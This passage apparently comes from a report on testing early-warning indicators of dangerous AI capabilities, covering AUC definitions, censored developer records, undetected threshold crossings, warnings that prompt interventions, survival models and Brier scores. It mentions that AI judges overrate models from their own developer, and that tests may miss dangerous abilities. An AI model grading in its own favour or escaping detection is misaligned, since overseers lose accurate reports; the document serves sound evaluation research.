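| Cumulative/dynamic | Crossed by month 12: P and Q | Not crossed by month 12: R and S | 0.75 |
| Incident/dynamic | Crossed in month 12: Q | Not crossed by month 12: R and S | 0.5 |
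| Incident/static | Crossed in month 12: Q | Not crossed by month 24: S | 1 |

The cumulative/dynamic definition fits a forecast window best, because a government that wants to know whether a crossing will come within a year cares about P as much as Q. The incident/static definition leaves out R, which is hard to classify because it crossed soon after month 12, and this omission makes the indicator look better.

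A fifth developer, T, might have a score of 8 and stop publishing results at month 8. Under the cumulative/dynamic definition, the AUC would then be 0.83 if T crossed the threshold by month 12 and 0.67 if it did not. Leaving T out gives 0.75 but hides this uncertainty. Kamarudin and colleagues list methods that use censored records such as T's, including some that remain valid when cases with high scores are more likely to drop out.

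These methods still work only if, among developers with similar scores, those that stop publishing are no more dangerous than those that continue. That is doubtful for AI, since a company may withhold results because its model has become dangerous. The usual data can't show how often this happens.

### Crossings that nobody notices at once

The date on which a company announces a crossing may be well after the date on which its model became dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a model of this delay. They placed AI danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and assumed that tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there. If tests detect danger at a constant rate *r* for each unit on the scale, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing by the time AI reaches level *y* is:

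e^(−r × (y − 5))

Less testing at high levels of danger makes a large difference. The table gives the chance that the crossing is still unnoticed at level 10:

| Detection rate from level 5 to 6 | Same rate up to level 10 | Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 41% |
| 2 | Less than 0.01% | 9% |

These rates are only illustrations, because nobody knows the true ones. Still, the example suggests that a developer should prepare tests well above the threshold, because otherwise an AI model that the first few tests miss may stay undetected.

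A delay in discovering that a model has crossed a capability threshold can distort an ROC test in both directions. Suppose a model crosses the threshold at month 11 and the developer discovers this at month 13. A warning given at month 0 with a twelve-month window was correct, but the analyst will score it as a false alarm. A warning given at month 12 will appear to have come a month early, although it came a month after the crossing.

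An analyst can instead record the dates of the last test that showed a model below the threshold and the first test that showed one above it. Scoring the warning against each date shows whether the delay could change the result. Doctors have similar records when a disease begins between two check-ups, and *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* examines how to calculate an AUC from them. But the two dates bracket the crossing only if the earlier test was sensitive enough to detect the ability.

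### The same test for indicator and outcome

An indicator can appear to predict an outcome because both contain the same measurement error. Suppose half of the variation in models' scores comes from quirks of a test that affect each developer's models in the same way every time, and the other half comes from an ability that changes unpredictably from one model to the next. Early and later scores would have a correlation of 0.5, even though the early score could not predict the later ability. Overlapping time periods had a similar effect in the salmon simulations.

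This problem affects much of the AI record because developers often use the same tests for their warnings and their designations. AI models sometimes also do the grading, as they did for Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If one AI judge grades both the early test and the later one, its errors will make the early test look more predictive than it is.

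It would be better to base the outcome on a different kind of evidence. For example, the indicator could be an automated biology test, and the outcome could come from a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. Such trials are slow and expensive, so they would cover few models. The novices may also be less determined or less skilled at using AI than a real attacker.

### Warnings that people act on

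As with threatened species and bank capital, a warning that prevents harm will look false if it is judged by whether harm occurred. Suppose ten of 50 systems would cause harm if nobody intervened. An indicator warns about eight of those ten and four of the 40 safe systems. Developers respond to every warning and prevent six of the eight harms, so those six correct warnings would be counted as false.

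| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody had responded | 8/10 = 80% | 4/40 = 10% |
| In the actual record | 2/4 = 50% | 10/46 = 22% |

The warnings about the six prevented harms now count as false instead of correct. If developers had prevented all eight harms, the true positive rate would have been zero.

Using a capability as the outcome avoids much of this. Locking down a model's weights or blocking dangerous requests makes harm less likely but doesn't change the underlying model's abilities, so the company should test the model without its safeguards. Bova and colleagues warn against reporting only the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, since people may then treat a dangerous model as safe.

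Some responses to a warning change the capability being forecast. A company might pause training, as OpenAI did with Astra, or remove dangerous material from the training data. If the pause delays a threshold crossing until after the forecast window, a correct warning will look false. The analyst can record each response and repeat the test without the affected cases, but those were probably the most dangerous ones, so excluding them introduces another bias. Calculating an indicator in secret and not acting on it until the test is over would give clean data, but nobody should withhold a serious warning to get a better estimate of the AUC.

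### Survival models

Survival models predict when an event will happen, and they can use cases in which it hasn't happened yet. Bansal and Heagerty (2019), in *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods*, describe the most common one, the Cox model:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × e^(β × M)

The hazard λ(t) is the rate of crossing at time *t* among systems that have not yet crossed. *M* is the indicator, and λ₀(t) is the hazard when the indicator is zero. If β is 0.1, a developer whose indicator is 10 points higher has 2.7 times the hazard (e¹).

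The Cox model accounts for steady growth better than an ordinary AUC does. Each time a developer crosses the threshold, the model compares its indicator with those of the developers that have not yet crossed on that date. Because the date is the same for all of them, the passage of time alone can't make the indicator look predictive. With only one developer in the record, there is no one to compare it with, and every value of β fits equally well.

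The standard form of the model assumes that β never changes. This assumption would fail if, for example, benchmark scores became less informative as AI models approached the maximum score. To look for changes in β, researchers can use a landmark analysis, in which they refit the model at several dates, each time using only the cases without an event so far. But each estimate averages over all the time after that date, which can hide a change. Researchers can also let β vary smoothly over time. When Bansal and Heagerty tried both methods on data from cancer patients, this second method showed the trends more clearly. But estimating a changing β takes more events than AI has had.

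Bansal and Heagerty point out that an indicator can have a significant effect on the hazard and still separate dangerous cases from safe ones poorly. A survival model would therefore supplement the true and false positive rates, not replace them. Like an ROC curve, it also needs independent cases and a stable definition of the event.

### Scoring probabilities

If forecasters give probabilities instead of simple warnings, an analyst can use a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance that the threshold will be crossed can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying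 0%.

The Brier score takes calibration into account, which the AUC ignores, and it can be calculated without any safe cases. If ten out of ten developers cross the threshold, a forecaster who gave each a 90% chance scores 0.01, and one who gave each a 50% chance scores 0.25. But a forecaster who always says 100% would get a perfect score of zero. Only safe cases can expose such a forecaster, so the lack of them is still a problem for the Brier score, though a smaller one than for the AUC.

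To score an indicator this way, an analyst must first convert its values into probabilities. With only a handful of past threshold crossings, that conversion is mostly guesswork. Using people's forecasts avoids this step, but the score then measures the forecasters' judgement as well as the indicator.

### Simulating the missing cases

Simulation can supply cases missing from the historical record. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection*, Boettiger and Hastings fit two models to a single record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards collapse. They then simulate 500 new records from each model. The stable simulations serve as safe cases and the drifting ones as dangerous cases, which is enough to draw an ROC curve.

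They compared two indicators. One was a rise in variance over a moving window. The other, a likelihood ratio, measures how much better the drifting model fits a record than the stable one does. The table gives the share of drifting records that each indicator caught with a false positive rate of 5%:

| Source of the original record | Rising variance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | 25% | 61% |
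| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance did no better than chance. The ice core had 121 data points, compared with 16 for the water fleas, which helps explain why the likelihood ratio worked much better on the ice core. Boettiger and Hastings call this test a best case for both indicators, since the simulated records follow the assumptions the indicators rely on.

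The same approach could provide the false positive rate that Anthropic did not publish for its slope ratio. Suppose progress had not sped up at all, so that the true ratio was 1, and the only error was in Mythos Preview's score. Given how much such an error changes each ratio, 2.5 points would be enough to push the ratio past a trigger level of 2 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, while it would take 6.7 points with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the false positive rates are roughly:

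| Typical error in the score (standard deviation) | Breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | Breakpoint at Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11% | Less than 0.1% |
| 4 points | 27% | 5% |

The longer window is much safer in both rows, which is useful to know even without a precise estimate of the error. The rates depend heavily on that estimate, and they would be higher if the calculation included errors in the other scores or Anthropic's freedom to choose among several breakpoints. A simulation of steady progress also can't include a training method that nobody has thought of yet.
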